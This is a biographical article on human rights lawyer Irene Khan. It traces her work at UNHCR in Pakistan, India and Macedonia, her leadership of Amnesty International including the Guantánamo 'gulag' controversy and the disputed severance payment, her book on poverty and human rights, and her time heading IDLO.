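# Irene Khan: her career from UNHCR and Amnesty International to UN Special Rapporteur

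## How did Irene Khan come to human rights law, and what did she do at the UN refugee agency?

Irene Zubaida Khan (born 24 December 1956 in Dhaka) is a Bangladeshi and British human rights lawyer and, since August 2026, Bangladesh's ambassador to the United Nations. She worked for the UN refugee agency for 21 years before she became widely known as the head of Amnesty International. Her main posts run as follows, mostly on the dates in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Irene Khan*, a staff profile, and The Daily Observer's *Irene Khan takes charge as UN envoy* (2026):

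- 1980–2001: the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR), at headquarters in Geneva and in several countries
- 2001–2009: Secretary General of Amnesty International, in London
- 2012–2019: Director-General of the International Development Law Organization (IDLO), in Rome
- 1 August 2020 to 31 July 2026: UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression
- since 28 August 2026: permanent representative of Bangladesh to the United Nations, in New York

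These jobs were in different kinds of institution. Intergovernmental organisations are set up by states and have states as members. The UN is the largest, and IDLO is a small one. UNHCR is part of the UN and dates from 1950. According to ICVA (2025), a network of humanitarian organisations, its original task was to lead and coordinate international action to protect refugees. It also has a mandate for stateless people. The High Commissioner answers to the UN General Assembly, and an Executive Committee of member governments reviews the agency's work. UNHCR can bring a host country money, tents and legal expertise, but it works there only as far as the government allows.

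Amnesty International is a campaigning organisation that belongs to its members. Its Secretary General, the paid head of the London secretariat, answers to an elected board. Amnesty can criticise any government but has little to offer them. Khan felt the difference when she moved there from UNHCR. In *Fighting disinformation to survive*, a United Nations podcast interview, she recalled asking her Amnesty colleagues what she was supposed to offer a government after criticising it.

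A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected member states. The Council appoints rapporteurs after a competition that begins with a written application, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Secretariat Issues Call for Applications*. Unlike a permanent representative, who speaks for a government and follows its instructions, a rapporteur takes no instructions from any government.

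### From Dhaka to Harvard

Khan already wanted to be a lawyer, like her barrister grandfather, when war broke out in 1971 in East Pakistan, where she lived. The war ended with East Pakistan's independence as Bangladesh. Khan was fourteen according to her date of birth, though she and her interviewers have given ages from twelve to fifteen. Her family stayed in Dhaka throughout the war because a paralysed grandfather who lived with them could not be moved. She saw bodies in the street, and bullets came into the house.

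Khan said in a profile carried by the Taipei Times (2008) that the war shaped her approach to law "as a means of protecting people's rights" rather than powerful interests. More recently, she has said that she calls access to information in wartime a survival right because her family, who distrusted the local radio, listened to the BBC at night to work out whether to stay or flee. Her father, a doctor, went out at some risk to treat wounded civilians. According to Rodgers, in *Irene Khan*, a 2009 profile for The Independent, she learned from her family that a professional, middle-class household has a responsibility for others.

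The war had wrecked the schools, so in 1973 her parents sent her abroad. Concern, an Irish relief organisation working in Bangladesh, arranged places for Khan and a sister in Northern Ireland, which was then also in conflict. Khan went to a Catholic school in County Down, where she learned Irish history, while her sister went to a school with mostly Protestant pupils and learned British history. Khan told the United Nations that she learned from the contrast how education shapes attitudes, and she connected it with today's need to teach people to judge what they read online. She also said that being a Muslim let her move between the two communities, which kept apart.

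She then took a law degree (LLB) at the University of Manchester and a master's at Harvard Law School. Amnesty International's *Irene Khan* (2009), the fullest of her official biographies, gives her specialisms as public international law, which governs relations between states, and human rights. Sources differ on the year of the Harvard degree. Rodgers gives 1978, but Harvard Law School, which should be the more reliable source, lists her as an LL.M. of 1979. The later date also fits her memory that the Iranian Revolution was going on while she was there, with supporters of both the Shah and the Islamists in her class. She left school in Northern Ireland in 1975, so a three-year degree at Manchester would have ended in 1978, and Rodgers may have attached that year to the wrong degree.

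Harvard seems to have influenced Khan's choice of career more than Manchester did. She told Harvard Law School that English legal training prepared students to be barristers or solicitors, and that she could not picture herself dealing with property and corporations. At Harvard, where students argued about politics, she encountered law as an international subject and decided on a career in human rights. TIME's *In search of global values*, an interview from her first year at Amnesty, also dates her interest in the field to Harvard. This is slightly at odds with the story about 1971, but the two accounts are compatible if the war gave her the motive and she learned at Harvard that human rights could be a profession, which is roughly how she tells it herself.

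In 1977, during her Manchester years, she helped to found Concern Universal, a development organisation. The biographies that mention this do not say what her role was. Concern Universal is a different organisation from the Concern that arranged her schooling.

In 1979 Khan went to Geneva on a human rights fellowship from the Ford Foundation, to the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers that defends human rights and the rule of law. Amnesty International describes her there as a human rights activist, IslamiCity's *Irene Zubaida Khan Becomes First Woman, Asian and Muslim to Head Amnesty* (2001) describes her as a legal assistant, and Khan describes herself as an intern.

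### Geneva and Pakistan in the 1980s

Khan joined UNHCR partly by luck. She met some of its staff at a social occasion in Geneva, and they told her that the agency was hiring because so many people were fleeing Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, many of them by boat. Her interviewer, Ivor Jackson, had a fearsome reputation as a lawyer. He was writing a paper for the Executive Committee on extradition (handing a suspect over to another state) and how it affects refugees, and he asked her about little else. Khan had written her master's thesis on extradition, and she says Jackson concluded that she must know as much about everything else. She started at the agency in 1980.

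Khan worked in what UNHCR calls protection, the legal side of its work, which includes making sure that people who flee are recognized as refugees and that no state sends them back into danger. One of her first tasks concerned children whose parents had put them on the boats alone, sometimes hoping that a Western country would accept the child and later the family. UNHCR had rules for adults and families but none for unaccompanied minors, and Khan worked on writing them. Later she helped set standards for refugee women. Much of that work dealt with practical matters, such as whether the path from the tent to the latrine was lit.

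Her first field post, in 1982–83, was in Islamabad, Pakistan. UNHCR knew how to run its huge camps for Afghans there, but it was much less sure what to do with Iranians, who were arriving one by one as the new regime turned on the communists and other parties. Their claims needed individual interviews. Khan did many of these and was heavily involved in setting up the agency's first office in Karachi.

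She also went into the Afghan camps with a senior woman colleague and a female interpreter to talk to women inside their tents, where male staff could not go. The male camp leaders objected, saying that three women without children were unsuitable company for their wives. Once inside, the visitors looked into the cooking pots. If a woman had no yoghurt because she had received no milk powder that week, and UNHCR knew it had distributed some, then somebody had diverted it, and staff could trace where. Asking the camp leaders would not have revealed the problem, because they controlled the supplies. Khan says such visits led to better systems of food distribution, though this is her own account, given some forty years later.

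There is little information about her work during the rest of the decade. IslamiCity mentions postings in Southeast Asia, Britain and Ireland, but gives no dates and doesn't describe the work. From 1991 to 1995 she was senior executive officer to Sadako Ogata, who headed the agency as High Commissioner. Amnesty International gives only the title and years for this post, but it was evidently close to the top of the agency. In her next post, she led the agency's work in one country.

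### India, 1995–1998

In 1995 UNHCR made Khan its chief of mission in India. She was then the youngest person representing the agency in any country. Her job was to run the office, deal with the host government and answer to headquarters in Geneva for the programme and its budget, all of which were difficult in New Delhi.

India had not joined the 1951 Refugee Convention, the treaty that defines who is a refugee and what host states owe them, and it had no refugee law of its own. Obi and Crisp (2000), in *Evaluation of UNHCR's policy on refugees in urban areas*, a review in Delhi by UNHCR's own evaluation unit, found that the agency had no legal status in India. India let Afghans in and let them stay once UNHCR had recognised them as refugees, but gave them no right to work. Yet in 1995, the year Khan arrived, India joined UNHCR's Executive Committee, the group of governments that oversees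 the agency, as the United Nations record of the committee's October session shows.

UNHCR had far fewer refugees registered in India than the 200,000 IslamiCity says Khan was responsible for, so that figure can only be a count of all refugees in the country. Most of those registered were Afghans, whose number peaked at almost 26,000 in 1993 and was around 15,000 in 2000. The Indian government was largely responsible for other groups. More than 55,000 Jumma people from the Chittagong Hill Tracts in Bangladesh, Khan's own country, had fled to the Indian state of Tripura after massacres in 1986. *Country Report on the Refugee Situation in India*, by the South Asian rights group HRDC, complains that UNHCR had no access when India and its neighbours arranged returns between themselves. UNHCR reported that voluntary returns of Sri Lankan Tamils from India stopped in April 1995, when peace talks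 in Sri Lanka collapsed and the war resumed.

So in practice the job centred on the Afghans in Delhi, where the dispute was about money. Since 1981 UNHCR had paid them a monthly allowance for rent and food. By 1992–93, after a new wave of arrivals, the allowances took almost 80 per cent of the Delhi budget, and the programme was the most expensive of its type in the world. In 1993, two years before Khan arrived, the office began ending the payments and offering many families a single grant instead, worth up to a year's allowance, to help them start earning a living. About 24,000 people received the monthly allowance that year. The average number fell to 10,631 in 1995 and 2,494 in 1997.

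Assessments of the policy differed. A UNHCR inspector called it a "remarkable achievement" in 1996 and saw no major harm to refugees or staff. The South Asia Human Rights Documentation Centre, a persistent critic, replied in 1997 that the office had cut people off arbitrarily, with grants too small to start any business. Obi and Crisp thought the critics exaggerated but had a valid point. Some refugees had spent the grant on daily needs, and others had left the country, often illegally. With fewer people on its payment list, UNHCR was spending less, but this doesn't show that refugees had become self-reliant, especially where they could not legally work.

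In December 1997 UNHCR issued a worldwide policy on refugees in cities, and Obi and Crisp trace its emphasis on self-reliance largely to Delhi. They point out that the policy did not fit Delhi, because it assumed that refugees had secure legal status. From 1998 India made residence permits almost impossible to renew, and many refugees lost what livelihood they had.

Khan's responsibility for this is hard to determine. She inherited the policy, and most of the cuts had happened by 1995, but she was in charge of the office when the allowance list fell by a further three-quarters. Her official biographies mention the appointment but not the controversy.

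In 1998 she moved to head UNHCR's Centre for Research and Documentation. The biographies record no more than the title.

### Macedonia, 1999

Khan led the UNHCR team in what is now North Macedonia for three months during the Kosovo refugee crisis of 1999. On 24 March NATO, the Western military alliance, began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo, and Yugoslav forces drove Albanians out en masse. Many fled south to North Macedonia, where UNHCR counted 344,500 arrivals within nine weeks. The U.S. Committee for Refugees' *World Refugee Survey 2000* (2000) gives a figure of 360,000, equal to 16 per cent of the country's population, with a peak of 255,000 in mid-June.

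The worst problem was the border, though shelter was also a large one. About a quarter of Macedonia's people were ethnic Albanian, and the government feared that a large number of Albanian refugees would upset the ethnic balance. From 30 March its officials almost stopped entry at the Blace crossing, and by 3 April as many as 65,000 people were waiting in the open. The government relented only when other countries promised help with shelter and agreed to fly some refugees out. By UNHCR's count, 96,000 were eventually flown out.

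UNHCR held that a country must unconditionally admit people fleeing danger. *The Kosovo refugee crisis* (Suhrke, Barutciski and colleagues, 2000), an independent evaluation that UNHCR commissioned, reported that some donor governments thought the agency was pushing Macedonia too hard, while some human rights groups thought it was not pushing hard enough. A Macedonian minister told Reuters (*Macedonia*, 1999) that the agency was there to assist refugees, not to make policy about them. Amnesty International, which Khan would be running two years later, was among the critics of the airlift, arguing that the rush to evacuate left refugees' rights poorly protected.

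Khan told Rodgers that she used to go to the crossings in the evening and watch thousands of people walk over. One night the Macedonians decided that they had taken enough, and guards began pushing people back to where the Serbs were waiting. Some of those people were never seen again, she said, and UN officials could only protest. She gave no date, but her description fits 5 May, when UNHCR staff saw about 1,000 refugees kept out and then forced back into Kosovo, as the agency announced the next day (UNHCR 1999). The Irish Times' *Macedonia's border closure surprises UN* reported that the agency had no warning. The government afterwards promised to keep the border open. The U.S. Committee for Refugees estimated that Macedonia turned back at least 20,000 people over the whole crisis, in breach of refugee law's ban on forced return.

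Khan cannot be credited or blamed for the operation as a whole, because Dennis McNamara, UNHCR's special envoy for the region, stood above the country teams and handled much of the negotiation and press work. UNHCR's annual account of the Macedonian operation does not name her. Suhrke and colleagues found that refugees in the region generally got adequate help, with death rates well below the usual emergency threshold. They also found that UNHCR was slow to send staff, had too few senior people for the diplomacy and sometimes gave junior staff jobs that were too big for them. They blamed these failings mainly on management and several years of shrinking budgets. The office in Skopje, the capital, was small before the crisis. During the emergency, more than 156 international staff worked there on mission, alongside 100 temporary local recruits, so whoever led the team was also building it.

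Later in 1999 Khan became deputy director of international protection, the second-ranking post in the Geneva department responsible for the legal work she had started in. Under the 1997 policy on refugees in cities, the department's resettlement section had to approve any request to find a new country for a refugee who had already left a safe one without permission. Khan's own work in the department during her last two years at UNHCR is not on record. She left in 2001, when Amnesty International appointed her its Secretary General.

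## What did she change at Amnesty International, and why was her departure disputed?

Khan became Secretary General in August 2001, the first woman, the first Asian and the first Muslim in the post. Peter Benenson, a London lawyer, had founded Amnesty in 1961 to free "prisoners of conscience", people jailed for their beliefs or identity who had not used or advocated violence. Groups of members took on particular prisoners and wrote letters to the governments holding them. Amnesty published its first report on torture in 1973, and a few years later it opposed the death penalty in every case. Nearly all of this work concerned what states did to people in their custody.

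### The wider mandate

Amnesty's members had argued through the 1990s about whether to broaden its work. In the month Khan started, their national delegates settled the question in Dakar, Senegal, at a meeting of the International Council, then Amnesty's highest authority. The Council still gave priority to grave abuses of the rights to physical and mental integrity, freedom of conscience and expression, and freedom from discrimination, but it made this work part of a mission to promote all human rights. This let Amnesty take up economic, social and cultural rights, such as the rights to food, housing, health care and education.

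So Khan did not make the decision, and she had arrived too late to influence it much. WEXFO, a forum on freedom of expression that has hosted her as a speaker, says that Amnesty expanded its mandate under her leadership. That fairly describes what came afterwards, because her secretariat had to turn the principle the Council had agreed on into research and campaigns.

The usual objection was that Amnesty would lose its focus. A letter asking a government to release a named prisoner has a clear recipient and a clear demand. It is much harder to say who has violated the right to health of a village with no clinic. The ministry may have no money, or may have spent it on schools, and campaigners in London have no special standing to tell it how to choose. Kenneth Roth, then the head of Human Rights Watch, made a version of this argument in a 2004 article. He thought groups like his get results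 by exposing and shaming, which works only if they can show what the violation is, who is responsible and what the remedy would be.

Khan answered that the two kinds of rights depend on each other. In her foreword to Amnesty's *Report 2005*, she pointed out that the poor are more likely to be victims of crime and police brutality. More than a billion people lacked clean water, she wrote, and 121 million children did not go to school. She argued that governments could not meet the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2015 on poverty, health and education, without an equal commitment to all human rights.

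This doesn't really answer Roth, since a problem can be grave without being one that Amnesty is good at solving. The cases Amnesty later chose are a better reply. When a city sends bulldozers into a slum without notice, someone gave the order and someone can stop it. Roth accepted cases like that, because he wanted rights groups to concentrate on economic harm caused by arbitrary or discriminatory conduct. In practice, the two sides were closer than the argument suggests, though the mandate Amnesty adopted went well beyond Roth's limits.

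### Three campaigns

Amnesty launched Stop Violence Against Women, its first global campaign on the subject, in March 2004. Amnesty was used to dealing with governments, but husbands and relatives commit much of this violence, so the campaign relied on the legal argument that a state shares responsibility if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate and punish private violence. It aimed to get discriminatory laws repealed and protective ones enforced. In 2005, Khan warned of a backlash against women's rights from "conservative and fundamentalist elements".

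In 2007 Amnesty adopted a policy that no woman should face criminal penalties for an abortion, and that women should have access to one after rape or incest, or when pregnancy endangered their life or health. A Vatican cardinal then urged Catholics to stop giving Amnesty money. The policy is perhaps the clearest example of how the wider mandate could lose it support, because members who had joined to free prisoners now belonged to an organisation with a position on abortion.

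The Sydney Peace Foundation gave Khan its Peace Prize in 2006, partly for identifying violence against women "as a massive injustice" and a priority for peace campaigners. The prize recognized her advocacy; it is much harder to establish whether the campaign reduced violence. Women's groups had worked on the same laws for decades, and Khan gave them credit for the treaties and policies that already existed.

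Her opposition to unlawful detention began soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came within weeks of her arrival. In January 2002 the United States opened a detention camp for terrorism suspects at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. Amnesty wanted the detainees charged and fairly tried, or released. It also opposed secret detention and the transfer of prisoners to countries that practised torture. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that Guantánamo detainees could challenge their detention in American courts, though detainees' lawyers probably did more than Amnesty to win the court rulings. President Obama ordered the camp's closure in January 2009, but it was still open when Khan left.

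In May 2009 she launched Demand Dignity, the campaign that went furthest in carrying out the Dakar decision. It covered slums and forced evictions, maternal deaths, abuses by companies, and the legal enforcement of economic and social rights. In her book *The Unheard Truth*, published the same year, Khan argued that poverty should be treated as a human rights problem.

The campaign's most concrete early result was in Sierra Leone. Khan presented a report there in September 2009 on women who died because they could not pay for care, and in April 2010 the government abolished healthcare charges for pregnant women and young children. Amnesty deserves only part of the credit, since Britain and other donors had backed the reform and helped pay for it. Khan had left Amnesty before the charges were abolished, seven months after the campaign's launch.

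### "The gulag of our times"

Khan's foreword to the 2005 report, which Amnesty published on 25 May, covered Darfur, the UN's failings, poverty and violence against women. Almost all the attention went to half a sentence, in which she wrote that the camp at Guantánamo had become "the gulag of our times", entrenching arbitrary and indefinite detention in violation of international law. The gulag was the Soviet system of forced-labour camps. At the launch Khan said "of our time", and the press used both versions.

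The Bush administration responded within days. At a press conference on 31 May the president called the allegation absurd and said it came from "people who hate America", according to CBS News' *Bush Calls Amnesty Report 'Absurd'*. Vice-President Cheney said he was offended. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, called the comparison "reprehensible". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported his view that people who made such charges "lose any claim to objectivity or seriousness".

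Critics outside the government were harder for Amnesty to dismiss, because several of them also opposed what was happening at Guantánamo. The Washington Post's editorial "American Gulag" lamented that a trustworthy institution had lost its bearings and joined a partisan fight. Anne Applebaum, who had written a history of the gulag and used Amnesty's old reports on Soviet prisons, called the comparison of Guantánamo to the gulag infuriating. In *Amnesty's Amnesia*, a column carried by The New York Sun, she wrote that some 25 million people were arrested in Stalin's lifetime and that millions died of starvation and overwork.

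Applebaum's more important objection was that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had no court that could order the government to change its policy on prisoners and no press that could investigate a scandal, and would not have allowed an independent report by somebody like Khan. She said American detention and interrogation practices appalled her precisely because they were not intrinsic to the country's political system. She also thought Amnesty had given up its neutrality and made it easy for the administration to dismiss the charges.

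Pavel Litvinov had been a Soviet prisoner of conscience, and Amnesty had adopted his case. In *No American Gulag*, Litvinov (2005) described a call from an old friend on Amnesty's staff, who asked whether he would support Khan's statement. Litvinov asked whether his friend didn't think there was "an enormous difference". "Sure," the friend replied, but added that the phrase drew attention to the detainees. Litvinov thought the United States should be held to the higher standard of its own constitution, and that hyperbole put Amnesty's authority at risk.

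The Weekly Standard (2005) accused the human rights movement of inconsistency for comparing the American government to the operators of Soviet death camps and then asking the same government to rescue Darfur. This objection is weaker, because one can ask a powerful state both to obey the law and to use its power well. Khan made roughly that point to Bush in a letter of 8 June, which Amnesty International (2005) published. She wrote that as long as the United States held hundreds of people in Cuba without charge or trial, it could hardly expect the Cuban government to heed its concerns about human rights.

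Khan also had defenders. Edmund McWilliams, a retired State Department officer who had monitored the abuse of prisoners in the Soviet Union and Vietnam, wrote to The Washington Post that he saw parallels. He listed fatal beatings, waterboarding, and prisoners hidden from the Red Cross, almost all without consequences for senior officials. The Nation's *Torture in the US Gulag* conceded that the hundreds of prisoners at Guantánamo did not compare with Stalin's millions, but called the analogy fair for an international network of cells holding people without charge. The broadcaster Daniel Schorr (2005) took a position in between in *Guantánamo*, expecting the camp to rank in American history with the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

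Khan defended the phrase herself in a 22 June editorial, *USA* (2005), calling it a metaphor. She argued that Guantánamo had become an icon of the arbitrary misuse of state power, as the gulag had been in Stalin's time, and that saying so was very different from comparing it to a Soviet gulag. The distinction is hard to accept, because her explanation is itself a comparison, if a limited one. Her history is also loose. According to Litvinov, the word became a symbol only after Alexander Solzhenitsyn published *The Gulag Archipelago*. The book appeared in the 1970s, long after Stalin's death.

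Khan's comparison of Guantánamo to the gulag has some force on detention without trial at the will of the executive, the feature she named in the original sentence. It fails on numbers, forced labour, deaths and the camps' place in the political system. Much of the best evidence for it also came from places other than Guantánamo. McWilliams was writing about Bagram in Afghanistan and Abu Ghraib in Iraq as well, and the secret prisons that The Nation had in mind were more like the gulag, at least in their secrecy, than Guantánamo, which was publicly known. Later in the same foreword, Khan welcomed the US Supreme Court's judgments on the Guantánamo detainees as a reason for hope. This counts against her comparison, because no Soviet prisoner could have appealed to such a court.

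The phrase got attention. Khan complained that the administration had ignored two detailed Amnesty reports on its detention policies, one of 164 pages and one of more than 200. Now its most senior members were responding in person, but only to the word "gulag". In her letter to Bush, she had asked for an independent commission of inquiry, a special counsel to investigate officials, access to all detainees for lawyers and the Red Cross, and an end to secret detention. The argument about Stalin made it easy for the administration to avoid these demands.

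Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, later wrote in his history of the human rights movement that the criticism of Khan was exaggerated. He also thought the episode had probably contributed to a decline in Amnesty's prestige in the United States, though the decline had begun before 2005. His assessment seems about right, so the phrase probably did some damage in the country whose government Khan most wanted to influence.

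### The end of her contract

Khan's second term ran until 31 December 2009. In mid-2008 the International Executive Committee, Amnesty's elected board, began to discuss whether to offer her a third, and in mid-December it told her it would not. Peter Pack, who chaired the board, gave its reasons in Amnesty International's *A letter to all AI members and staff* (2011). The board had praised her "strong, decisive leadership" but believed two terms were enough for anybody. Khan argued strongly that it had reached the wrong conclusion.

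According to Pack, British employment law did not allow the board to let the contract run out after seven years without compensation. The board could change its mind, dismiss her, or pay her to leave under a confidential agreement. It feared that a dismissal would lead to a legal fight and damage Amnesty's work, so it chose the agreement, which Pack called the "least worst option". It then told members that the parting was amicable. In Amnesty International's *Q&A relating to the settlement with Irene Khan, former Secretary General* (2011), the board admitted that it had done this deliberately to avoid disrupting the organisation's work, and apologised for the effects.

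The agreement came to light through the accounts for the year to March 2010, which Amnesty published that December and British newspapers picked up in February 2011. Amnesty had recorded a payment to Khan of £533,103. Her annual salary was £132,490, according to Civil Society's *Paying off Khan was 'least-worst option' according to Amnesty's IEC chair* (2011), a report in a magazine for the charity sector. Pack at first said that the agreement barred both sides from commenting. Then, as MercoPress (2011) reported, he said that the board had considered it carefully and thought it best for Amnesty's work. On 25 February he gave members the breakdown:

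| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary, pension and overtime, April–December 2009 | £168,731 |
| Backdated salary increase, March 2008–March 2009 | £58,933 |
| Pension payments, time off in lieu and other back pay | £59,014 |
| Unpaid bonuses, 2006–2009 | £20,000 |
| Relocation and housing | £34,728 |
| Payment related to termination | £191,697 |
| **Total** | **£533,103** |

The headline comparison, four times her salary, was misleading because nearly two-thirds of the money was for something other than losing her job. The salary figure used, £132,490, also seems out of date. A backdated increase of £58,933 over thirteen months comes to about £54,000 a year, which would put her final salary near £187,000. That would explain why Pack described the termination payment as roughly one year's pay, when it was nearly a year and a half's pay at the older figure.

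Khan's solicitors, Russell Jones & Walker, wrote to the magazine on 21 March. According to Civil Society's *Irene Khan hires lawyers to clarify payment details* (2011), they said Amnesty was wrong to record the sum, which they put at £532,000, as her remuneration for a single year, because it included money owed from several earlier ones. Their list of what it covered was similar to Pack's: salary, back pay, benefits and the cost of moving back abroad. But they put the compensation and severance at £115,000 before tax, and said it settled a legal claim and grievances she had raised under her employment rights.

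That left a difference of £76,697 between the two severance figures. A likely explanation comes from the independent review that the board commissioned in March 2011 from Dame Anne Owers, a former chief inspector of prisons. Amnesty gave the full report only to members who asked for it. The most detailed public account is *The Irene Khan Affair* by NGO Monitor, a pro-Israel watchdog hostile to Amnesty. It quotes Owers as finding that Amnesty had paid £77,000 solely to help Khan with the tax on her settlement, "a wholly inappropriate use" of its funds. If Khan's lawyers left this sum out and Pack included it, both sides' figures could be correct.

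If NGO Monitor quotes her accurately, Owers was harsher on the rest of the board's case. She put the total at £561,736 and judged only around 40 per cent of it contractually necessary, whereas Pack had claimed that a substantial majority reflected contractual entitlements. She found no evidence that the board had been advised, as Pack said, that a year's pay was normal in Britain, and she called the payments to Khan and her deputy "seriously excessive" by British standards.

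NGO Monitor isn't wholly reliable. It cites Pack's letter for the claim that the payments made up 4 per cent of Amnesty's budget, but the letter contains no such figure. NGO Monitor's main point still stands, because Amnesty International (2011) itself referred to "excessive payments" when it accepted all of Owers's findings that December.

The payout to Khan's deputy, Kate Gilmore, reflects worse on Khan than her own does. Khan was entitled to bargain for herself as her contract ended, and it was the board's job to refuse excessive terms. But the board also decided that Gilmore should go, and it asked Khan, who was also leaving, to negotiate the terms on Amnesty's behalf. Gilmore received £325,244 by Pack's count. According to NGO Monitor, Owers found that Khan had supplied terms significantly more generous than Amnesty's lawyers considered necessary. The board, which had little experience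 of personnel matters and worked largely by email and telephone, seems to have had nobody in a position to stop the deal.

The news was also awkward for Khan because she had sat on the board of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, since January 2010. The commission said it had no jurisdiction over the payment because the company that had employed her was not a charity. She resigned from the board on 14 March 2011. Civil Society's *Irene Khan resigns from Charity Commission board* (2011) quoted her explanation that she no longer lived in Britain and could not give the work enough time.

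Amnesty set up a committee with outside members to oversee senior pay. Elected board members also became directors of the company that employed the staff, replacing the senior managers who had held that role in Khan's time. The British section estimated that about 1,000 of its supporters left in 2011 over the payments. Kate Allen, the director of Amnesty International UK, wrote in December 2013 that nobody in the organisation disputed that the board had been wrong to agree to the payments, or that Pack had described them incorrectly. Pack had stood for re-election to the board and lost.

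## What did she argue about poverty and law, and what did she do at the International Development Law Organization?

Khan made the case behind Demand Dignity in *The Unheard Truth: Poverty and Human Rights*, published in October 2009, during her last months at Amnesty. She wrote it with David Petrasek, a human rights specialist. Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, wrote the foreword. Khan and Petrasek (2009) call poverty "the world's worst human rights crisis".

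### Why higher incomes are not enough

Khan argued that poverty includes deprivation, exclusion, insecurity and lack of voice, as well as low income. She based this on what poor people say about their own lives. In Democracy Now!'s *Amnesty International Head Irene Khan on "The Unheard Truth"* (2009), a broadcast interview, she said that they talk about discrimination and fear as well as about going without. Girls can't get to school, and members of ethnic minorities can't get jobs. People are afraid of losing their work or their homes, and nobody in authority listens to them.

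So a government can raise incomes and leave much of poverty in place. In her launch statement, carried in Amnesty International's *The Unheard Truth* (2009), Khan said that investment may improve a farmer's harvest but won't stop an unscrupulous landowner from taking the land. Her starkest example is Ciudad Juárez in Mexico, where women from the poorest parts of the country came to work in export factories and did earn more. Over the following years, hundreds of women disappeared or were murdered while the authorities did nothing. The victims' mothers eventually organised and got meetings with the governor, but the killings had not stopped when Khan's book appeared.

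She therefore wants governments to treat housing, health care and education as legal rights, consult poor people about policies that affect them, and let them hold officials to account.

Cebu City in the Philippines is the book's best example of the difference this can make. The city was already spending money on housing, but it evicted people by force and rehoused them where they could not get to their jobs. Then a group began talking to the authorities, and trained local officials and the judges who heard eviction cases. Residents, officials and judges came together in an association, and the city developed a housing policy that took account of residents' needs. The case is good evidence that a government can waste money by not listening, but weaker evidence that rights make people better off, because Khan doesn't say in the interview how many families benefited or what happened to their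 incomes.

### The economists' objection

William Easterly, a development economist at New York University, had attacked the idea four months before the book came out, in response to Amnesty's 2009 annual report. In NYU DRI's *Poverty is not a human rights violation* (2009), he argued, much as Roth had, that a human rights claim is useful only if it identifies a victim and a violator, and that calling poverty a violation doesn't identify who should stop doing what. He added that a violation either happens or doesn't, while the line between poor and not poor is arbitrary and varies by country.

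Chris Blattman, another development economist, sided with Easterly, but his main worry was practical. In *Is poverty a human rights violation?*, he wrote that the rights approach ignores the incentives and initiative of the poor and leads to public works and handouts, though he thought it might be unmatched as a way to raise funds.

Sameer Dossani, who directed Amnesty's Demand Dignity campaign, replied to Easterly on Amnesty's behalf. In *Easterly on Amnesty's Poverty and Human Rights Campaign* (2009), he conceded that a lack of income is not in itself a human rights violation. But he said that contaminated water and missing health care are, and that governments are ultimately responsible for ending them.

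Khan's own answer depends more on results. She wrote that if the world protected poor people's rights, efforts to end poverty would "stand a far greater chance of success", in a passage quoted in the Times Higher Education review *The Unheard Truth* (2009). She also said that aid had often failed because it aimed at "enrichment rather than empowerment", and that in countries such as Chad it had enriched only the powerful. This is a fair reply to Blattman, because her approach relies on the initiative he says it ignores.

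Her answer is less effective against the older objection that rights don't settle whether a poor ministry should pay for clinics or schools. But appealing to rights can expose choices that officials would find hard to defend. Khan described water pipes that ran through Kibera, a huge slum in Nairobi, to supply rich neighbourhoods while its residents had no clean water.

The argument doesn't settle whether rights raise incomes, either. China is the obvious difficulty, because it had greatly reduced poverty while allowing little free speech. Khan can say that people without a voice are still poor in her sense, but that makes it true by definition that growth alone can't end poverty, and leaves the question about incomes open. Her hopeful example, Bangladesh, is also mixed evidence. She credited organisations such as BRAC and the Grameen Bank with helping to lower infant mortality and get more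 women into education and work, and saw this as people demanding their rights. But much of what these organisations provided was loans, health care and schooling, which Easterly and Blattman could accept without appealing to rights.

The Times Higher Education reviewer had a different objection, that Khan does not explain why the rich would make the sacrifices her programme requires. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly praised her criticism of the UN's approach to poverty, which it considered still shaped by the Cold War. But it called *The Unheard Truth* "noble but botched" and its first half tedious.

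### Other posts and honours

After leaving Amnesty, Khan spent two years without a full-time international post. According to The Daily Observer, she was consulting editor of The Daily Star, an English-language newspaper in Dhaka, in 2010–11, and a visiting professor at the State University of New York's law school in 2011. From 2009 to 2015 she was also chancellor of the University of Salford, in north-west England, a largely ceremonial role.

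Her other honours include the Pilkington Woman of the Year award in 2002 and a series of honorary doctorates, which began in 2007:

- Britain: Edinburgh, London (SOAS), Manchester, St Andrews, Salford and Staffordshire
- elsewhere: Ghent University, the American University of Beirut, Ferris University in Japan and the State University of New York

### An organisation of governments

IDLO began in Rome in 1983 as an institute that trained lawyers from developing countries, mainly through a twelve-week course. It became an intergovernmental organisation in 1988, when eight governments, including Italy, the United States and Sudan, joined as its first members, according to a later IDLO annual report. It now also helps governments draft laws, supports legal aid, and works with courts, prosecutors and village or customary justice systems.

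The organisation's Assembly of Parties, where every member is represented, meets each year to approve the budget and, when necessary, appoint the Director-General. By the end of Khan's term, the members were 36 states, including China, Egypt, Sudan and the United States, and the OPEC Fund for International Development, which finances projects in poorer countries. Khan therefore answered to some of the governments she had criticised at Amnesty. The organisation also depended on voluntary contributions from governments and other donors.

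According to the World Justice Project, a group that promotes the rule of law, IDLO's members elected her on 17 November 2011 and she took office on 1 January 2012. Some online biographies wrongly date the election to January 2012. She was the first woman and the first Asian in the post. She served two four-year terms, ending in December 2019 (IDLO, 2019). Jan Beagle, a UN official from New Zealand, succeeded her.

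### Growth from 2012 to 2019

IDLO's *Proceedings Meeting of the Assembly of Parties* (2019) records Khan telling members in her final report that she had found the organization in "deep crisis", short of money, morale and public profile. Some outside evidence supports her account, though an outgoing chief has reason to exaggerate the problems she inherited. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American government watchdog, examined IDLO because the United States was paying it to work in Afghanistan. In SIGAR's *Support for Afghanistan's Justice Sector* (2014), a State Department official counted four Directors-General between 2009 and 2013. IDLO itself had warned in November 2012 that its contingency budget would raise "critical questions" about its future.

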